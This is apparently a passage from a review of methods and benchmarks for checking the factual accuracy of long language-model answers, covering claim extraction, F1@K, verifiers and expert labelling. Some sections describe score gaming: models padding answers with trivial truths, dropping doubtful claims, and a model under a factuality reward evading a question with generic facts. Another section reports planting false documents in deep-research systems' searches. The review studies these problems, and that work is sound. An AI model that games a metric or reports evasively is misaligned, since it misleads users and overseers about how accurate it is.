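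Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human ones on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, across five language models used to run the systems. RefChecker is an earlier system that uses triples without qualifiers.

| Method | Average difference from human score |
|---|---|
| TriQua | 8.2 |
| TriQua, counting repeats | 8.6 |
| VeriScore | 8.8 |
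| RefChecker | 9.0 |
| TriQua, no partial credit | 9.6 |

TriQua came closest to the human scores with all five models, but the gains are small. Its correlation with them was 0.89 to 0.91, and RefChecker's was slightly higher with one model. The human scores also count atomic facts one by one, which favours a method that gives partial credit over VeriScore.

Partial credit suits some claims, such as population figures, better than others. If a reply gives the correct adult dose of a medicine but calls it the infant dose, half marks would be much too generous, even though only the qualifier is wrong.

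On LongFact answers, a language model judged that the answer supported 98.5% of TriQua's claims and 97.0% of VeriScore's. VeriScore's claims were more often self-contained (98.0% against 95.4%), but they sometimes included details that weren't in the answer.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether splitting helps when the text is short and the evidence is already available. With the larger of two Qwen models, checking each text whole gave an F1 score of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua and 83.6% for VeriScore. With the smaller model, whole-text checking led TriQua by about four points. Splitting might still help an auditor who has to search for evidence, because narrower claims allow narrower searches, but they didn't test that.

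### Splitting only the complicated sentences: ElementCheck

If whole sentences are often easier to check, an auditor could leave most of them intact. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this by drawing a small graph of each sentence. The nodes are the people, places, dates and other things the sentence mentions, and a line joins two nodes if the sentence states a checkable connection between them.

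ElementCheck leaves a sentence whole if its graph is connected and no two nodes are more than three steps apart. The sentence about Curie's Nobel Prize passes because the prize links the three winners and the year. "Curie worked in Paris, while Rutherford worked in Manchester" fails because nothing connects the two halves.

When a sentence fails, the verifier checks each of its connections separately, with the full sentence in view. The sentence counts as refuted if any connection is refuted, and as supported if the evidence supports them all. Otherwise, ElementCheck turns the uncertain connections into new claims and searches again.

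Wang and colleagues tested it on answers whose claims people had already checked, including a new set of 5,020 sentences from 380 responses. Their overall score multiplies coverage (the share of sentences that get a verdict) by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported sentences and on the rest. The table shows the results with GPT-4o mini, with scores averaged over three test sets and costs given per answer on the new set.

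| Method | Claims or sentences checked | Model calls | Searches | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 125.0 | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 45.3 | 33.6 | 47.4 |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 | 26.0 | 21.3 | 52.4 |

ElementCheck is clearly cheaper, but the scores need careful interpretation. Guessing at random on every sentence would score 50. SAFE's 51.6 comes mostly from covering 96.4% of the sentences, since its balanced accuracy is only 53.5%. ElementCheck's lead is more convincing with a stronger model, Qwen3-235B, where it scored 65.9 against VeriScore's 54.1.

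Coverage explains some of that lead. On the 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, again with GPT-4o mini, ElementCheck and VeriScore separated supported sentences from the rest about equally well (73.8% and 74.4%). ElementCheck did better when the systems also had to distinguish false sentences from those without enough evidence (57.1% against 51.8%).

The graph may also matter less than the design suggests. Wang and colleagues compared it with other ways of choosing the same share of sentences to split, about 37%. Choosing with the graph gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, while choosing by sentence length, by the number of things mentioned or at random gave between 65.1% and 65.7%. The comparison left out the second search, but it suggests that splitting fewer sentences saves money almost regardless of which ones the auditor picks.

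Checking whole sentences also changes what the score means. In Bouchard and colleagues' data, evidence supported 72.3% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but only 46.2% of the sentences, because one wrong detail fails the whole sentence. Claim scores and sentence scores therefore can't be compared. Small claims also seem easier to grade consistently. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade a sample of Gemini's verdicts, the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of the sentences.

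### Precision, recall and F1@K

Written as a formula, factual precision is

precision = supported claims / checkable claims

The LongFact error rates that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 measure the other side of this, the share of claims that are wrong. Precision doesn't show how much of the subject an answer covers. Factual recall does, but it needs a list of the facts that a good answer should contain:

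recall = listed facts that the answer contains / all listed facts

Writing such a list for every prompt is a lot of work. SAFE's creators avoided it by choosing a target number of supported claims, K, and giving full recall to any answer that reaches it. They combined this with precision in a single score, F1@K, which VeriScore later adopted:

recall at K = the smaller of (supported claims / K) and 1

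F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

If an answer makes 20 claims and evidence supports 16 of them, its precision is 0.80. With K = 32, its recall is 16/32 = 0.50, and F1@32 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62. With K = 16, its recall is 1, and F1@16 is 2 × 0.80 × 1 / 1.80 ≈ 0.89. Lowering K from 32 to 16 therefore raises the same answer's score by about 0.27.

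No single K suits every question. A complete answer to a simple question may need only eight facts, which gives it a recall of 0.25 when K is 32. An answer about the causes of a war may reach 32 supported claims and still leave out half of what matters. The right K also depends on the extractor. In Magomere and colleagues' tests, FActScore's instructions produced nearly three times as many claims as another extractor, a difference that can nearly triple the same answer's recall. A published F1@K is therefore hard to interpret without the extractor's name and the value of K.

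### Recall against a list of reference facts

Liu and colleagues built FactRBench, a benchmark with lists of reference facts. It has 1,096 prompts, 649 from real conversations with language models and 447 from moderated Reddit forums on subjects such as history and engineering. For the Reddit prompts, VeriFact extracts the reference facts from highly rated human answers. The other prompts have no human answers, so four language models each write an answer, and VeriFact keeps the claims that evidence supports. The lists have about 70 facts each.

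One example shows what precision misses. When asked why English wasn't the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, although English was the most widely spoken. Everything in the reply passed the check, so its precision was 100%. But it never explained why, and its recall was 33.7%. (An executive order made English the official language in March 2025, so the question itself is now out of date.)

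Recall can also be distorted. GPT-4o, which helped write the reference facts for the conversation prompts, had a recall of 77.1% on them, ten points above Mistral-123B, which did not help write them. On the Reddit questions, where people wrote the reference answers, the two models had nearly the same recall, at 16.5% and 16.6%. GPT-4o's lead on the conversation prompts is probably largely due to being compared with its own answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results of all four models that contributed to the reference facts.

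None of the 12 models exceeded 17.5% recall on the Reddit questions. These scores are very low, but no concise answer would cover a whole list of claims, because each list combines nearly three human answers on average, including any digressions and anecdotes. Leaving one human answer out of the list and measuring its recall against the others would give a useful baseline. If good human answers also score around 20%, the models are performing well enough.

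### How a model can raise its score

A model that leaves out its doubtful claims will have higher precision. Bouchard and colleagues scored each claim in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies by how consistently the model repeated it when it answered the same prompt again. Dropping the less consistent half of the claims raised precision from 72% to about 90%, but for every 100 original claims, it removed about 27 true ones along with 23 false ones. Precision doesn't reflect this loss of true claims, which may be acceptable in a medical leaflet but not in a literature review.

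F1@K discourages very short answers, but it rewards padding. Below are the 20-claim answer and two ways of changing it.

| Answer | Supported / all claims | Precision | F1@16 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 / 20 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Only the four safest claims | 4 / 4 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Original plus 16 trivial or repeated truths | 32 / 36 | 89% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The padded answer contains the same four errors and nothing new of any use, yet it beats the original on all three scores.

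Merging duplicates deals with exact repeats but works less well on claims that overlap without being identical. For example, "Curie won a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" implies both "Curie won a Nobel Prize" and "Curie was a Nobel laureate". An auditor can drop any claim that follows from another claim in the answer.

Trivial truths are harder to remove, because "Warsaw is a city" doesn't follow from anything else in the reply. A list of reference facts stops such claims from raising recall, since they won't be on the list, but they still raise precision. The auditor could count only claims that help to answer the user's question, but this adds another judgement that a language model may get wrong. An easier safeguard is to report the number of false claims per answer beside the score, because padding can't lower that number.

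These incentives matter most if a developer trains a model on the score. An auditor should also watch for them when comparing prompts, because a prompt that invites a long, chatty answer may look safer than one that asks for ten precise dates.

### Checking how the claims fit together

A verifier that checks claims one at a time can accept two claims that contradict each other. For the company report with two different growth rates, it may find one article with the preliminary figure and another with the revised one, and accept both. If the company publishes no figures, the verifier marks both claims as undecided, and the score doesn't reflect the contradiction.

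Comparing the claims with each other would catch this. An answer with 50 claims has 1,225 pairs, but most pairs contain unrelated claims, so the auditor can group the claims by subject and compare only those in the same group.

The simplest way to handle a relation that the text states explicitly is to turn it into a claim. VeriFact does this when it adds "missing" claims about time and cause. If an answer states that a drought caused a famine, the extractor should list the causal claim as well as the claims that the drought and the famine happened.

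This doesn't work when only the order of the sentences suggests a relation, as in the misleading story about Amy from Zheng and colleagues. Splitting text more coarsely helped a little on MontageLie, their benchmark of such stories. AlignScore, which checks whole sentences, told true texts from misleading ones 56.6% of the time, while FActScore did no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini, which read each text whole, did best, but its score dropped from 68.8% on the easiest stories to 58.6% on the hardest.

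Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions. It checks both against the source, checks whether the events are in the right order, and combines the results into a weighted precision score. In Amy's case, the true order is violence, break-up, outing. Moving the outing to the front reverses two of the three pairs of events, which an order check would detect. Zheng and colleagues report that DoveScore beats existing claim-by-claim and sentence-by-sentence methods by over 8%. Even if this means eight percentage points above AlignScore, the result would be only around 65%, about as good as having GPT-4o mini read the whole text.

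*Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) instead checks an answer without a source. It breaks the answer into triples, links related ones in a graph, and judges each triple by how consistently the target states it and its neighbours in the graph. As a further check, it has a language model try to reconstruct the triples. This can reveal a claim that fits badly with the claims around it. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will look reliable, and the verdicts still apply to individual triples, all of which are true in a story like Amy's.

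DoveScore can rely on a source that gives all the events in order. Most long answers draw on many sources, and there may be no single source with all the events. To check the order, an auditor would have to find a date for each event and compare the dates, so one wrong or missing date could make a true account look misleading.

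## Establishing whether each claim in a long text is true

Once an auditor has split a long answer into claims, the verifier must decide where to look for evidence on each one, what to read and when to stop. It may overlook evidence or treat an unsupported claim as false. Auditors usually measure these mistakes against human labels, but experts also mislabel many specialised claims.

### From a claim to a verdict

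The verifier Fan and colleagues built for HALLUHARD follows the usual steps. Except on coding questions, target models must cite a source for every factual claim, so the verifier can check both the source and the content attributed to it. In one example, an answer includes the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA.

1. A language model writes a search query, such as the title of the paper. Each search returns five candidate sources.
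2. The verifier chooses a few of these to download in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
3. The language model decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the model refines the query and searches again, up to five searches in all.
4. The verifier cuts the texts into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
5. A language model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If it can't reach a verdict, another model with its own web search takes over.

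The SimpleQA paper exists and the citation is correct. But the paper requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails.

The stopping rule matters because a verifier that finds one supporting page will probably stop there, even if the next page would have contradicted it. Searching for longer reduces this risk but requires more computation.

### Why search snippets are not enough

SAFE runs a fixed number of searches for each claim and reads only the snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows under each result. This often works for facts in encyclopedias, whose main points tend to appear in the snippet. But evidence for a specialised claim may be in a table or deep inside a paper, where the snippet may not show it.

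One model's output included the claim that certain leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, contribute to a rare particle decay, and cited a review of the subject. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets it retrieved showed only that the review was about leptoquarks. Fan and colleagues' verifier opened the review, found the relevant discussion and accepted the claim.

Fan and colleagues compared three verifiers with the consensus of two postgraduate annotators, who spent around ten hours on ten answers to research questions.

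| Agreement | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two annotators | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the annotators | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI's web search with the annotators | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HALLUHARD's verifier with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |

HALLUHARD's verifier judged content correctly on only about seven more of the roughly 120 claims in these answers than SAFE did. Missing context explained half of the cases in which it was right and SAFE was wrong. In the other half, the two differed in how strictly they read the source. This is fairly weak evidence that reading full texts helps, although the leptoquark case shows why it should.

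Many of the verifier's own errors also happened because it was too strict. It rejected one citation because the article ended on page 645 rather than 644. It also rejected a claim about a book on learning because the target had added sample classroom questions that weren't in the book, though the annotators accepted the claim as a fair paraphrase.

For legal claims, one person reviewed 100 of the verifier's decisions and agreed with 94% on sources and 86% on content. In one disputed case, the verifier had rejected a genuine court citation because its search didn't confirm the volume and page numbers. An auditor who followed up on such a rejection would be investigating a gap in the search, not in the target's knowledge.

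### HALLUHARD's scores

Each of HALLUHARD's 950 questions opens a three-turn conversation, and another language model writes the two follow-up questions. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of law, research and medicine, and checked up to five claims per reply. They used all 200 coding questions but judged each reply as a whole. A coding reply fails if it contains at least one invented package, import or function, or a faulty installation command.

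The table shows the percentage of claims that failed, or of replies for coding. All the models date from 2025.

| Target | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
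| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

Opus 4.5's average failure rate of about 30% combines three rates for claims with one for whole replies. The average for only the three subjects with citations is 30.6%. Web search greatly reduced failures in research and medicine, but with search GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in coding. In May 2026, HalluHard's own *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* still listed a rate of about 30% for the strongest configurations.

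Checking the same number of claims in each reply stops long replies from dominating the score. Fan and colleagues also argue that this reduces the need to measure recall, but a model that makes only a few safe claims can still get a low failure rate.

With web search, most of the remaining failures were claims that cited real sources that didn't support them. On the research questions, 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference and 29.5% failed on content. A claim with a faulty reference normally fails on content too, so about 22% of its claims failed this way. The same calculation gives about 45% for GPT-5.2. The gap may partly reflect the models' choice of sources, because Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open.

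Failure rates rose in later turns for law, research and medicine, but fell for coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the faulty references in the first turn reappeared later. Harder follow-up questions may also explain part of the rise, since the model that wrote them was told to be specific. Asking the same follow-ups in new conversations would separate the two explanations. In coding, the follow-ups often narrowed a broad task to fixing a single function, which probably made it easier.

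A separate test used 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and made up more answers when it was real. An auditor who tests only with invented items could therefore overestimate how often a model declines questions it can't answer correctly.

### Supported, true or unverifiable

Checking a claim against its cited source doesn't always establish whether the claim is true. A model may describe a legal rule correctly but cite the wrong case, or it may accurately repeat a source that is wrong. Sometimes the available evidence isn't enough to decide whether a claim is true.

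HALLUHARD checks whether the cited source supports a claim, so its scores do not measure how often claims are false. This check suits a legal brief, where a bad citation is a serious fault even if the brief states the law correctly. To find out how often a model misinforms people, an auditor needs to check separately whether its claims are true.

In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) give both verdicts for answers to 230 real finance requests. They tested 18 configurations, each combining a model with the software that runs it and gives it tools. The first stage of checking looks for support for each claim in the trace, the record of what the system retrieved and calculated. If the trace is insufficient or contains conflicting information, the second stage looks for outside evidence.

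| Support in the trace | Verdict on truth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Grounded |
| No | True | Verified but ungrounded |
| No | Undecided | Unverified |
| No | False | Hallucinated |

Outside evidence confirmed 42.72% to 91.45% of the ungrounded claims, depending on the configuration, so counting every ungrounded claim as a hallucination would produce at least that share of false alarms. The real share could be higher, since some of the unverified claims may also be true. A model can state a well-known fact from memory without looking it up, and the trace then contains nothing to support it.

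Hallucinations and true but ungrounded claims can vary independently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucinated claim in only 0.9% of its responses, but 14.78% of its claims were true and ungrounded. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run with software called Pi, had hallucinated claims in 41.7% of responses, but only 1.48% of its claims were true and ungrounded. A ranking based on grounding alone could therefore place DeepSeek V4.1 Flash above GPT-6 Astra, even though it hallucinated in far more of its responses.

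Across all the configurations, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated. These rates are far below HALLUHARD's, partly because the definition of hallucination here is much narrower. It also excludes some false claims. If a tool returns the wrong share price and the model repeats it, the claim is grounded, so it doesn't count as a hallucination, though it can still lower the separate quality score. Kimi K3's claim that a toy company's shares had risen 16.6% that year does count, because the retrieved prices in the trace implied a fall of about 17%.

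The first stage agreed with expert labels on 92.33% of sampled claims and the second on 91.62%, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. These figures cover all the verdicts together, so they don't show how reliable the rare verdict "false" is. Zhou and colleagues therefore rechecked every claim the verifier had labeled false, and withdrew the verdict if the evidence didn't contradict the response. They didn't do the same for claims labeled true, so the correction can only lower the hallucination rate.

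*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 100 reports from each of nine "deep research" systems, which search the web and write a long report from what they find. Its verifier labels each statement, cited or not, as right, wrong or unknown. For all nine systems, it labelled more statements unknown than wrong. The table shows five of the systems, with percentages calculated from the average counts per report.

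| System (2025) | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% |
| OpenAI | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Perplexity | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% |

If the right and wrong verdicts are correct, between 3.9% and about 18% of Manus's statements are false, depending on how many of the unknown ones are false. The main score is the share of right statements, so it counts unknown statements the same as wrong ones. Gemini and DeepSeek have almost the same score, but DeepSeek's share of wrong statements is 1.5 times Gemini's.

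Distinguishing contradicted claims from undecided ones is especially important in an adaptive audit. If an auditor counts undecided claims as failures, its search will drift towards subjects with little evidence online, whether or not the target is wrong about them. The auditor should follow up on contradicted claims first and list the undecided ones separately for people to check.

### When the evidence is misleading

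Even a careful reading of a source leads to the wrong verdict if the source is false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote convincing documents supporting false conclusions and put them among the search results of deep research systems. Adding a single such document raised the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from zero to an average of 54.7% across six combinations of software and model. Documents that looked like research papers were the most persuasive.

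Zhu and colleagues also tested whether checking could correct the reports that these systems write. After one of the systems, DeerFlow, had finished a report, another agent using the same model checked it claim by claim and revised it. The share of reports with the false conclusion fell from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model.

The checking agent searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents and accept them again. Yet five models with web search had each identified every false document as misleading when they examined the documents one at a time. A verifier should therefore look for sources independent of those the target used. Zhu and colleagues planted the false documents, so the experiment doesn't show how often such documents turn up in ordinary searches.

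### How often experts are wrong

Low agreement between a verifier and human experts may result from the experts' mistakes. Wang and colleagues' verifier agreed with experts on 73% of 80 statements. When another expert, with help from GPT-5.2, rechecked 20 of the disputed statements, the verifier was found to be correct on 70% of them.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured expert error more directly by hiding claims with known answers among those the experts had to check. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field. Each student proposed research questions, received reports on them from three deep research systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. Part of the students' pay depended on passing this hidden test.

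The test set had 621 claims from 15 reports, and 143 of the claims had known answers. Huang and colleagues made 120 of these by adding an error to a real sentence. In one, they changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 soil bacteria to one in 300. In others, they swapped the findings of two papers or presented one factor among several as the main one. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source supported.

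Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Only 23 of the hidden claims were supported, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes came from accepting altered claims. Labelling every hidden claim unsupported would have scored 84%.

However, the 60.8% isn't the experts' accuracy on a typical report, because most of the hidden claims were false. Suppose an expert accepts 95% of supported claims and catches 54% of unsupported ones. This expert would score about 61% on the hidden claims, but about 84% on the rest of the test set, where 27% of claims were unsupported. The test does show that experts overlook many errors, even in their own field, but its 15 reports cover only five experts, with three reports each.

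### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues respond by treating expert labels as open to revision. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, works as follows:

1. Experts give each claim a label and a rationale, which together form the first version of the benchmark.
2. A verifier, called the challenger, checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it has to submit its own verdict with evidence.
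3. An auditor, who may be a person or another AI system, compares the two rationales and changes the label if the challenger's is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and only then does the challenger get its score.

After their initial round of labelling, the same experts acted as auditors for three rounds. They knew that their own labels and the challenger's could be wrong, but not how good the challenger was. Huang and colleagues built a verifier called DeepFact-Eval.

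| Round | Challenger | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85–86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audit rounds took about a third of the total expert time and removed more than three-quarters of the errors on the hidden claims.

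A breakdown of the decisions, whose totals match round 1, suggests that the experts didn't simply defer to the challenger. They changed their label 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the challenger was right, but only 17% of the time when they had been right and the challenger was wrong. The challenger alone would have scored about 73%, so the two together did better than either alone.

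Part of the improvement may come from experts looking at a claim a second time. A study could measure this effect by having a group of experts recheck their labels without seeing the challenger's evidence.

### The gain over SAFE

DeepFact-Eval looks for evidence more thoroughly than HALLUHARD's verifier. It reads the whole report for context, runs several different queries and summarises the documents it finds. Then it asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details the summary left out, and searches again if necessary.

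On the final labels, Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.4% for DeepFact-Eval and 55.9% for SAFE, both running on GPT-4.1. About 59% of the test claims were supported, so a verifier that accepted everything would have been more accurate than SAFE. SAFE recognised only 40.6% of the supported sentences. One reason is probably its use of snippets, since the evidence for these claims is often spread across a document. Another is that SAFE splits each sentence into smaller claims, and a single rejected claim was enough for the whole sentence to be marked unsupported.

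The comparison also gave DeepFact-Eval an advantage, because it had been the challenger in rounds 2 and 3 and had helped to change the labels, while SAFE was never used to challenge them. This is unlikely to explain a gap of 27.5 points, since SmolAgents had also been a challenger and scored only 68.8%, but it makes the size of the gain uncertain.

Tests on other datasets are more independent. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in a sample from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and with 55% in a sample from ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. Huang and colleagues then rechecked some of the disagreements and found many faulty labels, which raised the estimated accuracy on SciFact to 94.7%. This revised figure is probably too high, because they didn't recheck the cases where DeepFact-Eval and the label agreed, and both could be wrong there.

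### Could the labels drift?

Audit-then-Score has a similar weakness. A label changes only when a challenger disputes it, so a mistake that the expert and the challenger share will normally go uncorrected. In the breakdown of decisions, both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and none of these labels improved. If later challengers learn from similar data and use the same search engine, they may make many of the same mistakes, and the labels could come to reflect current models' answers.

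An auditor can also only choose between the arguments it receives. When Huang and colleagues had three AI verifiers audit one another, the labels were more accurate after the audit than before. But a weaker verifier auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits the result more than the auditor's skill does. A better auditor won't help much if neither side has found the decisive paper.

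They plan to use mainly AI auditors in future, with several safeguards:

- The hidden claims stay in the benchmark, so a fall in accuracy on them would reveal that the labels are getting worse.
- Experts review the labels again once the accumulated changes exceed about 5% of them.
- Every version has a record of its changes, and every published score must name the version.
- A new challenger can start an audit only if it does better on the hidden claims than the current labels do.

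The hidden claims are a good test for swapped references and altered numbers. They are less useful for disputed questions, where a popular but mistaken view could spread through the labels without affecting accuracy on the hidden claims. Under the 5% threshold, about 47 of the benchmark's 944 labels can change before an expert has to look at them. Requiring a person and an AI auditor to agree on every change made little difference. It raised accuracy on the hidden claims from 86% to 88% in round 2 but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in round 3.

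The rule about new challengers saves money, but it may keep out useful evidence. A verifier with a lower overall score can still find a paper that all the others missed, especially if it searches a different collection. Letting such a verifier contest individual labels, with an expert judging its evidence, would address the shared mistakes that a stronger version of the same system is likely to repeat.

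## Choosing prompts and claims for a long-form audit on a limited budget

Most of the work in a long-form audit goes into checking claims. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had people search online to check sentences from models' answers, which took about 12 minutes per sentence. At that rate, 100 sentences from one model take 20 hours. Automatic verifiers are faster, but they still have to search and read. An auditor therefore has to choose which prompts to use and which claims to check, and both choices affect what the results mean.

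### Prompts that other models answered badly

One way to save effort is to use prompts that have already caused errors. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *FactBench* from such prompts, which they found in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. They grouped the opening prompts by topic and kept about 4,200 that had checkable answers and would interest many people. They then used a verifier to check the logged answers and chose the 1,000 prompts with the worst answers for the benchmark.

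FactBench's three tiers, Hard, Moderate and Easy, have slightly misleading names because they depend on the strength of the model that wrote the logged answer. A Hard prompt is one that a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, answered badly, while an Easy prompt is one that a weaker model answered similarly badly. The tiers do predict how newer models perform. GPT-4o's factual precision, for instance, was 75.7% on Hard prompts and 91.6% on Easy ones.

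The grouping step also discarded 48.5% of the prompts because they didn't fit any topic. Many of these were narrow requests, and a model may well be weakest on those.

Chen and colleagues built FACTORY from Wikipedia titles instead. They had a language model write questions about the titles and kept the ones that Llama models answered with a precision below 60%. Human annotators then rejected or edited about a fifth of these prompts for problems such as ambiguity or having no answer online, which left 10,156. A "hard" set contains the 421 prompts on which Claude and GPT models had a precision of around 50%.

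On the hard set, six models from 2024 and 2025 had a precision of about 60%. People found no support for about 40% of the claims, which the paper's abstract describes as not factual. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with that paper, misreports the precision as about 40%.

The later paper measured even lower precision on the hard set. A version of DeepSeek V3 scored only 22.3%, although DeepSeek V3 was also one of the six models in the original test. But the original test gave each model 20 retrieved passages and had people judge the claims, while the later one gave the models no passages and used an automatic verifier. A precision figure for FACTORY therefore means little without these details.

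*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) generates new prompts for every run, which makes leakage less likely. In its LongWiki test, a language model reads part of a Wikipedia page and writes a question that needs at least a paragraph in reply. The test uses 250 of these prompts, 50 from each of five difficulty levels, which depend on how central the page is in the network of links between Wikipedia pages. It leaves out the least central pages because models would refuse too many questions about them.

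| Test | Source of prompts | Models whose errors shaped the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FactBench | Logged conversations | The models that answered in the logs |
| FACTORY | Wikipedia titles | Llama models, then Claude and GPT models |
| LongWiki | Wikipedia pages, chosen again for each run | None |

None of these tests adapts to the target model's errors during the audit. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call FactBench "dynamic" because they plan to add prompts as new logs appear. FACTORY comes closest to adapting, since three of the six models tested on it (Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o) had also helped filter the prompts. This probably puts those three at a slight disadvantage, for the same reason as in Li's analysis of voting panels. Chen and colleagues filtered the prompts only once, but note that they could have repeated the process.

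Filtering for prompts that models answer badly can also select prompts that are themselves faulty. Chen and colleagues found words such as "best" or "top" in 16% of FactBench's Hard prompts, which suggests that these prompts ask for opinions. One asks for the strongest countries in the computer game Civilization 5. An answer to an opinion question contains many claims that no evidence can settle, so its precision is low even if the target makes no mistakes. LongFact was not filtered for difficulty, but it also has faulty prompts, including one about the role of the United States in a treaty signed in 1494.

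### What the search should maximise

An adaptive auditor needs a score for each answer to decide where to search next. ProbeLLM scores short answers 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. This works badly for long answers, because an answer with many claims is more likely to contain at least one error. Most long answers from all but the most accurate targets would score 1, so the scores would do little to guide the search.

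Counting the errors would favour prompts that draw long answers, while dividing by the number of claims would favour obscure topics. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose a compromise for FactBench:

hallucination score = (contradicted claims + 0.5 × undecided claims) / √(all checkable claims)

With the square root, an answer four times as long with the same error rate scores twice as high. The table applies the formula to three invented answers.

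| Answer | Claims | Contradicted | Undecided | Share contradicted | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: history of a famous war | 60 | 6 | 3 | 10% | 0.97 |
| B: life of an obscure composer | 10 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0.95 |
| C: advice on choosing a laptop | 20 | 1 | 12 | 5% | 1.57 |

A search that maximised the number of errors would choose A, one that maximised the error rate would choose B, and one that maximised the FactBench score would choose C, even though the verifier found only one real error there. Without the undecided claims, C's score would drop to 0.22, the lowest of the three.

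Undecided claims distorted FactBench's own results. Llama 3.1 405B had lower precision on the Hard tier than Llama 3.1 70B (68.6% against 70.1%). The larger model made fewer claims that the evidence contradicted, but it used more subjective words such as "solid" and "well-known", and the verifier tended to mark claims with such words as undecidable. The choice of verifier made an even bigger difference. GPT-4o's precision on the Hard tier was 57.1% with FActScore and 87.4% with Factcheck-GPT, which relies on its model's own knowledge when it finds no evidence.

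Ignoring undecided claims is also risky, because if a target invents most of an obscure composer's life, the web may contain nothing that contradicts it. The auditor can ask the target for a source for each claim, as HALLUHARD does. The verifier can then establish that a source doesn't exist, which is a failure even if the claim itself remains undecided.

For most searches, it is probably best to start with the share of contradicted claims among those the verifier could decide. Checking the same number of claims in every answer limits the effect of length. However, a single error can still give a very short answer a high rate, such as 50% if it has only two claims. A simple remedy is to add ten imaginary claims to each answer, one of them wrong, before calculating the rate. The two-claim answer then scores 2/12, or 17%, while an answer with three errors in ten claims scores 4/20, or 20%.

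The tendency to select obscure topics needs a separate remedy. An auditor could compare answers only when their topics are at the same level of popularity, using levels such as those in LongWiki, or start from real users' prompts and stay close to them.

A search that looks only for errors will also pass over evasive answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives an example from training a model, where Chen and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for factual answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied in an early experiment that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts:

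reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

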